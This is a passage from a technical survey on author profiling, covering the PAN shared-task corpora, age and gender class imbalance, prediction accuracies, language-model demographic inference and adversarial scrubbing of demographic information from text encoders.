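All five classes still have an even number of authors, as do the five Spanish ones. Account closures alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the organisers probably dropped a woman of the same age group whenever a man left, and vice versa. This is harmless in a class of 188, but in the oldest class, which had ten people, two closed accounts could have removed four authors.

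The exact numbers also depend on when someone counted. *GronUP* (Busger op Vollenbroek, Carlotto and colleagues, 2016) describes an entry to the same contest and reports 436 English training authors, eight more than the organisers counted. Of these, 28 are aged 18–24, 140 are aged 25–34 and 80 are aged 50–64, with the other two classes unchanged. One cause may be that Twitter's rules didn't allow the organisers to hand out tweets. The download page, *PAN16 Author Profiling*, supplies only the tweets' web addresses, so users have to fetch the text themselves. Anyone who does so later gets only what is still online, which may no longer be half male and half female.

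### How uneven the ages are

The simplest measure of class imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which is 1 when all classes are the same size. For the 428 English authors in the 2016 corpus, it is 182 / 6, or about 30.

This ratio ignores every class except two. *Normalised entropy* uses all of them. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k classes, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

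where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 1 if all classes are the same size and 0 if everyone is in one class. For the 2016 corpus, the five terms in the brackets come to −0.170, −0.364, −0.364, −0.310 and −0.060, which add up to −1.268. Dividing 1.268 by ln 5, which is 1.609, gives 0.79.

Only six people are over 65, yet the entropy score of 0.79 sounds fairly close to even. A nearly empty class adds almost nothing to the sum, but a corpus with four equal classes and an empty fifth would still score 0.86. Entropy is therefore a suitable measure of how varied the authors are overall. For judging whether a program could learn how old people write, the ratio is more useful, and the count of six is more useful still.

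The two measures can even rank corpora in opposite orders, as these figures for the English training sets show:

| Training set | Age classes | Largest / smallest | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 social media | 3 | 7.8 | 0.80 |
| 2014 social media | 5 | 160 | 0.86 |
| 2015 Twitter | 4 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 2016 Twitter | 5 | 30 | 0.79 |
| 2016 Twitter, with everyone over 49 in one class | 4 | 7 | 0.88 |

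The 2014 social-media texts have by far the worst ratio, because only 14 of 7,746 authors are 65 or over. Their entropy is still higher than that of the 2016 tweets, because the other four age classes are nearly equal in size.

The last two rows describe the same 428 people, so merging the 78 authors aged 50–64 with the six older ones improves both scores without changing who is in the corpus. *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015) reports the same merger, with four age classes ending in "50+". Part of the apparent improvement in 2015 over the adjacent years comes from this change.

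The 2015 labels also differed in that users supplied them. The organisers recruited Twitter users who took an online personality test, stated their age and gender, and gave permission to use their tweets. Self-reporting avoids the errors of the degree table and doesn't exclude people without degrees, but recruiting through a personality test favours people who like such tests.

The volunteers were much younger than the authors from LinkedIn. Of the 152 in the English training set, 58 were 18–24, 60 were 25–34, 22 were 35–49 and 12 were 50 or over. People under 35 make up 78% of this corpus and 38% of the 2016 one. When the 2016 corpus is grouped into the same four classes, both have a normalised entropy of 0.88, so this measure does not distinguish the younger skew of this corpus from the older skew of the 2016 one.

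Rangel and colleagues call the age skew of 2015 considerable and explain it by the low number of people over 50 on Twitter. That is surely part of the reason, but how the organisers found people seems to have shaped the ages at least as much as the site did. The 2016 authors were also on Twitter, and 20% of them were 50 or over, compared with 8% of the 2015 volunteers.

The 2016 training and test sets were meant to differ in the kind of writing, but they also differ in the ages of their authors. People aged 18–24 make up 6% of the English training authors, 20% in the preliminary test on social media and 13% of the 78 bloggers in the final test. When a program does worse on a new kind of text, the different mix of ages may explain some of the drop. Only two of the 78 bloggers are 65 or over, too few to show whether any program recognises this group.

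### What the hotel reviews show about balanced sampling

The organisers aimed for equal numbers of women and men in the tweets and blogs, so nobody can tell how many women they would have found otherwise. For the 2014 hotel reviews, they published the numbers before and after sampling, so readers can check how many women there were originally.

The reviews come from TripAdvisor, a travel site, where an earlier project had collected 235,793 of them in February and March 2009. The organisers removed very short and non-English reviews, then kept only those by reviewers who stated both their age and gender in their profiles. This left 58,101 reviews, about a quarter of the original total.

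They drew the contest sample from these reviewers, taking 700 women and 700 men from each of the three largest age classes. From the two smaller classes, they took everyone of the less common gender and an equal number of the other. They left out the 45 reviewers under 18 because they were too few to be representative.

| Age | Women in source | Men in source | Male share in source (%) | Women in PAN sample | Men in PAN sample |
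|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 656 | 254 | 28 | 254 | 254 |
| 25–34 | 7,517 | 3,816 | 34 | 700 | 700 |
| 35–49 | 10,554 | 8,586 | 45 | 700 | 700 |
| 50–64 | 5,850 | 5,413 | 48 | 700 | 700 |
| 65+ | 547 | 1,079 | 66 | 547 | 547 |

Women make up 72% of the source authors aged 18–24 (656 of 910) and 34% of those aged 65 and over (547 of 1,626), and their share falls steadily with age. The PAN sample is 50% male at every age, so a researcher who had only the sample would not see this pattern.

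Sampling also changed the age distribution. The share of adult authors aged 35–49 fell from 43% in the source to 24% in the sample, while the share aged 65 and over rose from 4% to 19%. Normalised entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.97. The hotel reviews are the most even of PAN's collections by age, although the source reviewers were about as uneven as the Twitter users of 2016.

Sampling like this has two benefits. If most young authors in a corpus are women, a program may treat signs of youth, such as a mention of university, as signs of being female. Equal numbers at each age remove that shortcut. They also provide enough older authors to learn from, which is probably the greater benefit here, because age barely predicts gender in the source data. Guessing the more common gender for each reviewer's age would be right 58% of the time, compared with 57% for guessing "female" every time.

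The program's labels can be less reliable for ordinary reviewers than for the PAN sample. Suppose it correctly identifies 70% of women and 70% of men at every age. In the PAN sample, 70% of the authors it labels male are men. Among the 18–24-year-olds in the source, it would label 178 of the 254 men and 197 of the 656 women as male, so fewer than half of those it labels male would be men. Among reviewers aged 65 and over, only 54% of those it labels female would be women.

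The program still analyzes text as well as before, but the sample leads it, or the person relying on it, to assume that there are as many men as women, which isn't true of young reviewers. A company that wanted to know what young men think of its hotels would mostly be reading the opinions of young women.

Researchers can use the published counts to restore the original shares by weighting each person in the sample by the number of people they represent in the source. Each woman aged 35–49 would have a weight of about 15 (10,554 / 700), and each woman aged 65 or over a weight of one. This correction isn't possible for the tweets and blogs, or for the 2013 social-media texts, because the overviews don't give the counts from before sampling.

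Even the source doesn't represent everyone who reviews hotels, because it contains only people who chose to state their age and gender. If women over 65 are less willing than men to publish their age, part of the change in the male share reflects who states their age. The percentages still hold for the 44,272 adults in the table, so they show that balancing removed a real pattern from the data, whatever caused it.

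### Gender and age labels after 2016

PAN dropped age from its main profiling contest after 2016 but kept gender for several more years. PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017) covers tweets in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, with labels for gender and regional language variety. The 2018 contest again had gender labels, this time for users' images as well as their tweets.

*Overview of PAN 2019* (Daelemans, Kestemont and colleagues, 2019) describes two contests that differ in how they handle balance. In one, programs had to decide whether a Twitter account belonged to a bot or a human and, if human, identify the person's gender. Half of the 4,120 accounts in the English training set are bots, and the rest are split equally between men and women. The organisers labelled gender by the same method as before.

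The other contest covered celebrities, and its organisers left the shares as they were. They matched verified Twitter accounts to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and took each person's gender and year of birth from the entry. This gave them 48,335 accounts. They did not have to guess age from a degree or gender from a photograph, and PAN had a non-binary label for the first time. The labels are probably the most reliable in the series, but they cover only people famous enough for a Wikidata entry, and staff write some celebrities' tweets.

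Daelemans and colleagues also dropped age classes. Programs had to predict a year of birth, and an answer counted as correct if it fell within a margin that grew from two years for the youngest celebrities to nine for the oldest. Under the five-class system, mistaking a 34-year-old for a 35-year-old is an error, but mistaking a 35-year-old for a 49-year-old isn't. The new rule avoids this problem, though it allows larger errors for older people.

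By 2026, PAN's shared tasks no longer included predicting an author's gender or age. The *PAN* page of CLEF, the conference series that hosts the contests, lists five tasks for 2026, on topics such as detecting AI-written text, watermarks and plagiarism. PAN has run 82 shared tasks since 2007, according to Bevendorff (2026).

Other researchers still build on PAN's earlier designs. *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed* (2025) describes a new corpus of Urdu tweets labelled for age, gender, fame and occupation, the same four labels used in PAN's celebrity contest. *SPARC* (2026) introduces a corpus of transcribed speech. It treats PAN's contests as early work and notes that researchers now tend to regard guessing personal traits as a threat to privacy.

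That change affects how newer corpora get their labels. *SPARC* describes one collection of 520 real Reddit profiles, annotated by hand, which its makers have not released because the profiles are sensitive. Another covers more than 300,000 Reddit users and relies on phrases in which they disclose their own age or gender. It has the same weakness as the PANDORA figures, since it includes only people who mention their age. A third consists of over 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models, each from a profile that the researchers or their software invented, so the researchers know every writer's age and gender exactly.

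## Predicting an author's gender and age, and what the accuracy shows

The scores in the PAN contests can show whether women and men, or young and old people, write differently, which a count of authors can't. If a program predicts the gender of authors it has never seen, and does so better than chance, the texts of women and men in that corpus must differ. Dinan and colleagues relied on the same inference when they defined bias by a classifier's accuracy.

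When half of the authors are women, as in most PAN corpora, the inference has an exact form. If *a* is the program's accuracy, then

difference between the groups' texts ≥ 2*a* − 1

The difference is 0 if women and men are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose the phrase "my wife" appears in 12% of men's files and 2% of women's. A program that answers "male" when it finds the phrase and "female" otherwise would be right about 12% of the men and 98% of the women, so its accuracy would be 55%. The formula gives 0.10, the gap between 12% and 2%.

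So an accuracy of 55% can come from one phrase that most men never use. The formula also gives only a minimum, since a better program might find clues that this one missed. The result applies to one corpus, with its own topics and labels, so a claim about how men and women write in general needs further evidence.

### Training on tweets, testing on something else

In the 2014 contest, teams trained and were tested on the same kinds of text. In 2016, they had to train on tweets and were tested on other kinds of writing. The table shows the best accuracies on English texts, in per cent, from the two overviews by Rangel and colleagues. The last column shows the accuracy of assigning every author to the largest age class in the test set.

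| Trained on | Tested on | Test authors | Best gender | Best age | Always the largest age class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (2014) | Tweets | 154 | 73.38 | 50.65 | 37.66 |
| Hotel reviews (2014) | Hotel reviews | 1,642 | 72.59 | 35.02 | 24.36 |
| Blogs (2014) | Blogs | 78 | 67.95 | 46.15 | 41.03 |
| Social media (2014) | Social media | 3,376 | 54.21 | 36.52 | 29.03 |
| Tweets (2016) | Blogs | 78 | 75.64 | 58.97 | 41.03 |
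| Tweets (2016) | Social media | 348 | 55.75 | 38.79 | 29.31 |

For 2016, Rangel and colleagues provided a baseline that guessed at random. On English social media, it scored 54.02% for gender. The best program classified only six more of the 348 authors correctly, and 15 of the 17 programs did worse than the baseline. The baseline was lucky, since random guesses should average 50%, but the winning score is unimpressive even against 50%, because the best of 17 programs guessing at random would score almost 55% on average.

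Programs trained on the same tweets did much better on blogs than on social media. The best program on blogs correctly identified the gender of 59 of the 78 bloggers (75.64%), compared with 44 for the random baseline. The same program had scored 50.29% on social media.

The clues in tweets seem to carry over to blogs, but the poor results on social media may have little to do with the change of genre. The 2014 programs had 7,746 social-media authors to learn from, and the best of them reached only 54.21%, so the programs trained on tweets had almost no accuracy to lose. Rangel and colleagues conclude at one point that the change of genre hurt more on social media than on blogs, and at another that it had no effect there. For gender in English, the second conclusion fits the numbers better.

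Age in Spanish is a clearer case of a weakened signal. The best accuracy on Spanish social media fell from 48.94% in 2014 to 35.94% in 2016, while the largest class made up about 31% of the test authors in both years. Genre may not explain the whole drop, however, because the 2014 programs were trained on 1,272 Spanish authors and the 2016 programs on 250. The 2016 test also had only 64 authors, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

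For Dutch, teams trained their programs on tweets and tested them on 500 reviews by students. The best gender accuracy was 61.80%, and most programs scored close to 50%. One scored 41.60%, which is too low to be chance. Unless that program had a fault, some pattern associated with men in the tweets was associated with women in the reviews. The same team had correctly identified the gender of 69% of the English bloggers.

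If a clue to an author's gender or age fails in a new genre, it depended at least partly on the old one. For example, if a program identified the men in PAN's tweets by their talk about banking, its success would be weak evidence that men and women write differently elsewhere.

A clue that still works when the genre changes is better evidence, though not conclusive. PAN's tweets and blogs differ in genre, but the organisers found both sets of authors through LinkedIn and labelled them the same way. If women and men on LinkedIn tend to have different jobs, a program could pick up talk about work in the tweets and find it again in the blogs. The tweets also came from more authors, 428 compared with 147 in the 2014 blog training set, which may be why blog scores rose when the training genre changed.

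### When guessing the largest class looks like skill

The best age accuracy on English social media in 2016 was 38.79%, compared with 21.26% for the random baseline. Always guessing 35–49, the age group of 102 of the 348 authors, would have scored 29.31%, the same as the median program. The team that scored 38.79% later withdrew its entry without describing how it worked. The next best program was right about 112 authors, ten more than always guessing 35–49 would have been.

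On English blogs, always giving the same answer scores 41.03%. Of the 21 programs, eight beat that score, two equalled it and eleven did worse. The best scored 58.97%. On Spanish blogs, the best program scored 51.79%, which means it classified 29 of 56 bloggers correctly, compared with 26 for always giving the same answer.

The organisers also measured how many age classes each guess was from the correct one. The average on English social media was 0.91. Always guessing 35–49 would give 0.92, because that class is in the middle and never more than two classes from the correct one.

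*Balanced accuracy* removes the reward for a constant answer. It is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes so that each counts equally. The English blogs have 66 authors under 50 and 12 who are older. Suppose a program labelled them like this:

| True age | Labelled under 50 | Labelled 50 or over | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60 | 6 | 90.9 |
| 50 or over | 6 | 6 | 50.0 |

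The program is right about 66 of the 78 authors (84.6%), the same as a program that always answers "under 50". The first program's balanced accuracy is 70.5%, while the second's is 50% because it never identifies an older author. PAN has equal numbers of men and women, so plain and balanced accuracy are the same for gender. For age, the overviews give only plain accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether any program recognised the oldest authors.

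PAN's 2019 contest on celebrities left the classes unequal in size and changed the scoring, using macro F1 (Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast, 2019, *Overview of the Celebrity Profiling Task at PAN 2019*). For each class, F1 combines the share of members that a program finds with the share of the program's guesses for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with each class weighted equally. Always answering "male" was 71.7% accurate but had a macro F1 of 0.278.

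The winning program had an accuracy of 92.6% and a macro F1 of 0.726 in predicting gender. Its F1 was 0.951 for men, 0.881 for women and 0.307 for non-binary people. The corpus had only 50 non-binary people among its 48,335 celebrities. The leading programs mostly misclassified non-binary celebrities as women. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because it should lead the programs to guess men, the largest group. The programs predicted age best for people born between about 1980 and 2000, less well for older celebrities, and not at all for younger ones.

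### Topics and doubtful labels

An accuracy of 92.6% suggests large differences between men's and women's tweets, many of which are probably differences in topic. Wiegmann and colleagues found that the women were more often performers or creators, such as writers, and that the young men were very often athletes. A program that recognises tweets about a match will identify many men without using differences in phrasing. Rangel and colleagues found that simple counts of words and short phrases, which easily pick up topics, generally worked best in PAN's 2014 contest too.

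*SPARC*, the corpus of podcast transcripts, offers a partial check. GPT-5-mini, a language model, rated how likely two speakers were to have the same sex label, based on about 200 words from one and 20 utterances from the other. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, its error rate was 37.7% for speakers from different episodes, where chance is 50%, and 43.7% for speakers from the same episode, who probably shared a topic. Its advantage over chance was therefore about half as large within episodes. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, had error rates of 42.0% and 42.2%, so its advantage didn't seem to depend on whether the speakers shared an episode.

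Neither model did much better than chance at predicting whether two speakers belonged to the same age group. This may be due as much to errors in the labels as to the speech itself. Software inferred the labels from the speakers' voices, and in a check of 50 recordings, its age labels matched the majority view of three listeners only 64% of the time, compared with 98% for sex.

Random label errors move measured accuracy toward chance. If a program is right about 75% of authors and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Systematic errors can raise measured accuracy instead, as could happen with the Yelp reviews that an older classifier labelled.

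Sometimes the labels depend mostly on the instructions to annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the language-learning company Duolingo, describes how annotators followed more detailed guidelines to relabel short sentences for the kind of speaker they suggest. For "male" and "female", agreement between the old and new labels was almost perfect in Japanese and Italian (above 0.9) but close to chance in English and Chinese (below 0.1). The researchers had deliberately picked many disputed sentences, so agreement across the full collection would be higher. Even so, a program that matched one set of English labels could fail badly on the other.

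Four language models from 2024 and 2025 then labelled the same sentences. The best F1 scores were 93.3% for female speakers, 89.4% for elderly speakers and only 43.9% for children. These scores measure how well the models followed the guidelines, not whether women and men write differently, because the labels are based on what a sentence like "We are boys" says or implies, and nobody knows who wrote the sentences.

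### Language models that guess without training

The PAN programs learned from labelled authors, whereas recent studies often use a general-purpose language model without giving it any examples. Such a model relies on associations it already has, so a low score doesn't show that the groups write alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Llama 3.1 predicted gender no better than chance, but trained classifiers had an F1 score of 0.694 on the same texts, so the texts did contain clues. For age group, the F1 scores were 0.351 for the trained classifiers, 0.244 for random guessing and 0.121 for Llama.

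More recent models do somewhat better on gender. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 predict gender and age from single conversations in PRISM, whose participants had reported both. The model answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. It was right about gender 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always choosing the largest group. For age, its accuracy was 50.5%, slightly less than the 52.8% for always choosing the largest group.

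Kimi predicted "male" and "18–34" too often. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money, so the scores may understate what the model can do. A single conversation also provides little evidence of a person's gender or age.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used far more text per person. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users stated traits such as their age or gender, and had Llama-3.3-70B guess those traits from the rest. The F1 score, weighted by the size of each group, was 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the gender signal.

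Average accuracy doesn't show which groups the model misclassifies. The model labelled half of the women as men, so its balanced accuracy for gender would be only 75% even if it had recognised every man. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign that a user was a man and contemporary interests as a sign that a user was young. These rules may well be right more often than not in a group where most programmers are men, but they fail for a woman who writes software or a 50-year-old who follows current music.

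*DAIQ* (2025) tested models on text without such evidence by giving them neutral questions and having them guess who was asking. The models showed a weak tendency to answer "male", often describing the asker as an investor or a software engineer, and they associated questions about care and wellness with women. Since the questions were neutral, these guesses reflect the models' own associations rather than information about the people asking.

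Models can also predict gender and age from information outside the text, and their accuracy then doesn't measure differences in writing. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes models that looked up accounts on a social network. The models predicted gender about as accurately for suspended accounts as for others, which suggests that they relied mainly on users' names. One of them, Llama-3-8B-Web, labelled no account as female, and the GPT models predicted women's ages less accurately than men's.

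### A teenager who writes like an adult

A tendency to guess "young" isn't universal. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman listed comforts such as a home and a car, and a 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for ice hockey. The models matched the answers to the three writers, a task where random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, they estimated the ages without being given options, and Lee scored the estimate for the 17-year-old.

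| Model | Correct matches (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | 17-year-old matched correctly (%) | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 92 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 50 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 10 | 0 |

An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17. Even Claude Fable 5, which nearly always matched the boy to his answer, usually got his age wrong when it couldn't work by elimination. The models' confidence didn't predict their accuracy, since DeepSeek V4 was the most confident and the least accurate.

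Lee used only these three answers and chose them because they go against stereotype. Asking each model about them dozens of times gives a precise result for this set but doesn't show how often models misjudge teenagers in general. The test does isolate a mistake about genre. The boy was writing for a teacher, and most of the models took his formality as a sign of age. When Lee added a sentence asking them to consider that writers adapt to their audience, one model improved by 21 percentage points and another reached almost perfect accuracy, but the three weakest didn't measurably improve.

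### Personality judgements in 2023

*Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested how a model's personality judgments change when it is told an author's gender or age, instead of asking it to predict them. GPT-3.5 judged personality from the tweets of 294 English-language authors in PAN's 2015 corpus, who had also taken a personality test. With the tweets alone, it rated 74.8% of the women as high in openness, a trait linked to creativity. When the prompt also stated that the author was a woman, the figure rose to 82.3%.

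The paper lists 174 women, but its percentages fit 147, half of 294. If 147 is correct, the gender label changed the number of women rated low in openness by 11. The number of men rated low rose by three. The model was also more likely to rate older authors as low in openness when given their age.

Average accuracy across five personality traits fell from 55.5% to 55.2% when the model was given gender, and to 54.0% when it was given age. According to the authors' own test results, 51% of the women and 52.4% of the men were high in openness, so the gender label pushed the model toward predicting a difference that was almost absent from the data.

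## Gender and age information inside trained classifiers

A classifier can pick up clues to an author's gender or age even when it is trained for another task, such as telling cheerful tweets from gloomy ones. If "uni" often appears in cheerful tweets, for example, the classifier may learn to use the word, which is also a clue to the author's age. If a company used such a classifier to screen job applicants, it might treat them differently by age even though it was never given their ages. Researchers look for this information in the numbers the classifier computes from a text before it produces an answer.

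### Encoders, task classifiers and probes

Many text classifiers have two parts. An *encoder* turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x), called its *representation*. A *task classifier* turns those numbers into an answer, c(h(x)). Training adjusts both parts to fit the correct labels, y.

To look for gender information in a trained classifier, researchers freeze its encoder and run texts by women and men through it. They then train a small new classifier, called a *probe*, to predict each author's gender from the encoder's representations alone. Gender is the *protected attribute*, z, a trait that the original classifier's decisions aren't supposed to depend on. If the probe does better than chance on texts it wasn't trained on, gender has leaked into the representations, and researchers call the probe's advantage over chance *leakage*.

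Suppose a program predicts whether a tweet addresses someone, and it represents each tweet with two numbers. The first is high if the tweet contains "you", and the second is high if it mentions university. A probe could use only the second number to predict age, even if the task classifier uses only the first.

### Leakage in PAN's tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets from PAN's 2016 corpus, whose organisers had worked out the tweeters' gender and age from LinkedIn profiles. They divided the tweeters into two age groups, 18–34 and 35 or over. They chose a task with no inherent connection to gender or age, which was to predict whether a tweet, with the username deleted, had mentioned another Twitter user.

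Their encoder was an LSTM, a kind of network that reads a text word by word. They trained it on 160,000 tweets and tested it on 10,000. Each set was split evenly between the two genders or age groups, and between tweets with and without a mention, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Gender accuracy (%) | Age accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier trained to predict the attribute itself | 67.7 | 64.8 |
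| Probe after training on mentions, balanced data | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Probe after training on mentions, 80/20 data | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| Probe after adversarial training, balanced data | 58.5 | 57.3 |

The first row shows how well the network predicted gender or age when that was its only task. The second shows that an encoder trained only on the mention task also contained a good part of the gender and age information.

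Real data are rarely so balanced. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a collection of CVs in which women are rare among managers but common among everyone else. To imitate this, they selected tweets so that one gender wrote 80% of those with one label and 20% of those with the other. Overall, men and women still each wrote half of the tweets.

However, they trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets. In the 80/20 data, a probe could do well using only the mention answer. If the representation revealed the correct answer for 77% of tweets, a probe that guessed the gender associated with that answer would be right 66% of the time (0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2). On balanced tweets, the same method would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

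Correlating gender with the answer raised gender leakage from 60.1% to 64.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, the margin of error is about one percentage point if the tweets are independent, so the increase is probably real. Correlating age with the answer raised age leakage from 59.4% to 59.7%, which could easily be chance.

Accuracy on mentions fell slightly in the gender experiment, from 77.5% to 76.8%, and rose in the age experiment, from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the encoder had kept more clues to gender because they helped with the task, its accuracy should have risen in the gender experiment too. Elazar and Goldberg don't explain this, and one result for each attribute is too little to show how much skewed labels affect leakage in general.

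Gender and age information also leaked from DeepMoji, a general-purpose encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suited a sentence. Probes on its representations predicted gender correctly 67.2% of the time and age 67.1%, roughly the same as the network that Elazar and Goldberg trained directly to predict those attributes.

### Training an encoder to hide gender

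One way to remove the information is *adversarial training*. The researchers add a third part, an adversary, which tries to predict gender from the representation while the encoder tries to make it fail. In symbols, the two sides pursue these goals:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(adv(h(x)), z)

L is the *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss. It adjusts the encoder and task classifier to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss, and λ sets the weight given to raising the adversary's loss.

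Suppose λ is 1, and one version of the encoder has a task loss of 0.50 and an adversary loss of 0.60. Its total is −0.10. Another version has losses of 0.55 and 0.69, for a total of −0.14. Training prefers the second because its total is lower, although it is slightly worse at the task. (A loss of 0.69 is what the adversary would get by giving each gender a probability of 50%.)

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary. The probe predicted gender with 58.5% accuracy and age with 57.3%. This is probably because the encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary, which kept changing as the encoder changed, while the new probe trained on a fixed representation.

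To check whether the encoder had hidden gender only in the tweets it had trained on, the researchers trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. The probes still scored 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. In a parallel experiment on race, the tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which may not have appeared often enough in training for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

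Stronger adversaries reduced leakage somewhat. With five adversaries at once, gender leakage fell to 54.1%, while accuracy on mentions fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. Raising λ to 5 gave the lowest age leakage, 53.2%, but reduced accuracy on mentions from 74.7% to 69.0%. No setting worked best for both attributes, and none removed all the leakage.

### Do the clues carry over to other authors?

PAN's 2016 corpus has only 436 English training authors, so a probe might learn what those particular people tweeted about. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment to test this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who weren't in the training data, then tried the same probes on tweets from other sources and on PAN's 2014 texts. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

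| Test texts | Gender, ordinary encoder | Gender, adversarial encoder | Age, ordinary encoder | Age, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out PAN 2016 authors | 56.79 | 53.74 | 67.86 | 53.45 |
| 100 other Twitter authors | 50.92 | 52.57 | – | – |
| Tweets from Crowdflower | 51.63 | 50.74 | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.85 | 49.95 | 50.63 | 55.12 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.44 | 49.28 | 51.03 | 50.26 |
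| Social media | 50.34 | 48.34 | 50.32 | 50.16 |

The probes still beat chance on the held-out PAN authors, but their accuracy was almost always close to 50% elsewhere, even on other tweets. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on accidental patterns in one sample, and that these patterns wouldn't bias the program's decisions about new texts. They also asked 28 people to judge whether men or women had written the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently. The ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and by women.

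The first row of the table is less certain because the corpus supplied about 390 tweets per author, so 10,000 tweets would come from only about 26 people. A few easily recognisable authors could explain why the 67.86% for age is higher than the 64.8% that Elazar and Goldberg reached by training a network directly to predict age.

The other rows show that the clues the probe learned from PAN don't transfer well to new texts. The encoder may still represent gender in those texts through other clues, which a probe trained only on PAN would miss. To check this for hotel reviews, researchers would have to train a new probe on them.

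These scores are also for single tweets. Pooling the roughly 500 tweets from each new Twitter author, as with the Weibo replies, could reveal much more, even with a single-tweet accuracy of 52.57%.

### The Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, tried a more elaborate form of adversarial training on BERT, a stronger encoder. They inserted a small network, the "scrubber" s, after the encoder, which gives a new representation u = s(h(x)). An adversary d then tries to predict gender from u. The encoder, scrubber and task classifier together minimise

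L(c(u), y) − λ₁H(d(u)) + λ₂δ(d(u))

The first term is the task loss. H is the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. A prediction of 50% male and 50% female has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Subtracting H lowers the scrubber's loss when the adversary's prediction is more uncertain. The last term, δ, is roughly the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct label, so the loss is also lower when that probability is low.

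With two labels, the scrubber can make δ small without removing gender from the representation. It can do this by leading the adversary to answer "female" for every man and "male" for every woman. A newly trained probe can then recover gender by learning the reversed rule. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues noticed this and used δ only for Funpedia, which has three gender labels. The formula in the 2018 experiments has a similar weakness, since an adversary that assigns high probability to the wrong label has a very high loss.

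For the dialogue datasets, the task was to label an utterance's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and the protected attribute was the gender of the person discussed (ABOUT). For PAN's tweets, the task was again to predict mentions, and the protected attribute was the author's gender or age. The table shows how well a probe predicted the protected attribute from pretrained BERT, from BERT after ordinary training for the task, and from BERT after scrubbing.

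| Dataset and attribute | Probe F1, original BERT | Probe F1, after task training | Probe F1, after scrubbing | Description length, after task training | Description length, after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender (ABOUT) | 56.8 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 1.29 | 1.73 |
| Wizard, gender (ABOUT) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 1.47 | 1.95 |
| ConvAI2, gender (ABOUT) | 80.3 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 1.58 | 1.93 |
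| PAN 2016, gender (AS) | 60.9 | 68.6 | 48.6 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| PAN 2016, age | 57.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 1.85 | 1.97 |

Ordinary training made gender harder for the probe to detect in the dialogue datasets and easier in PAN's tweets. Scrubbing brought the probe's performance close to chance in almost every case, with little loss in task performance. The F1 score for mentions in the PAN gender experiment was 89.7 with and without scrubbing, and the score for sentiment in ConvAI2 fell only from 95.6 to 95.3.

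### Minimum description length

The last two columns show the *minimum description length*, which measures how hard it is to extract an attribute. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations of a thousand texts, but only the sender knows the authors' genders and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the representations reveal gender, the receiver can predict most of the labels, and the sender needs few bits to correct the rest.

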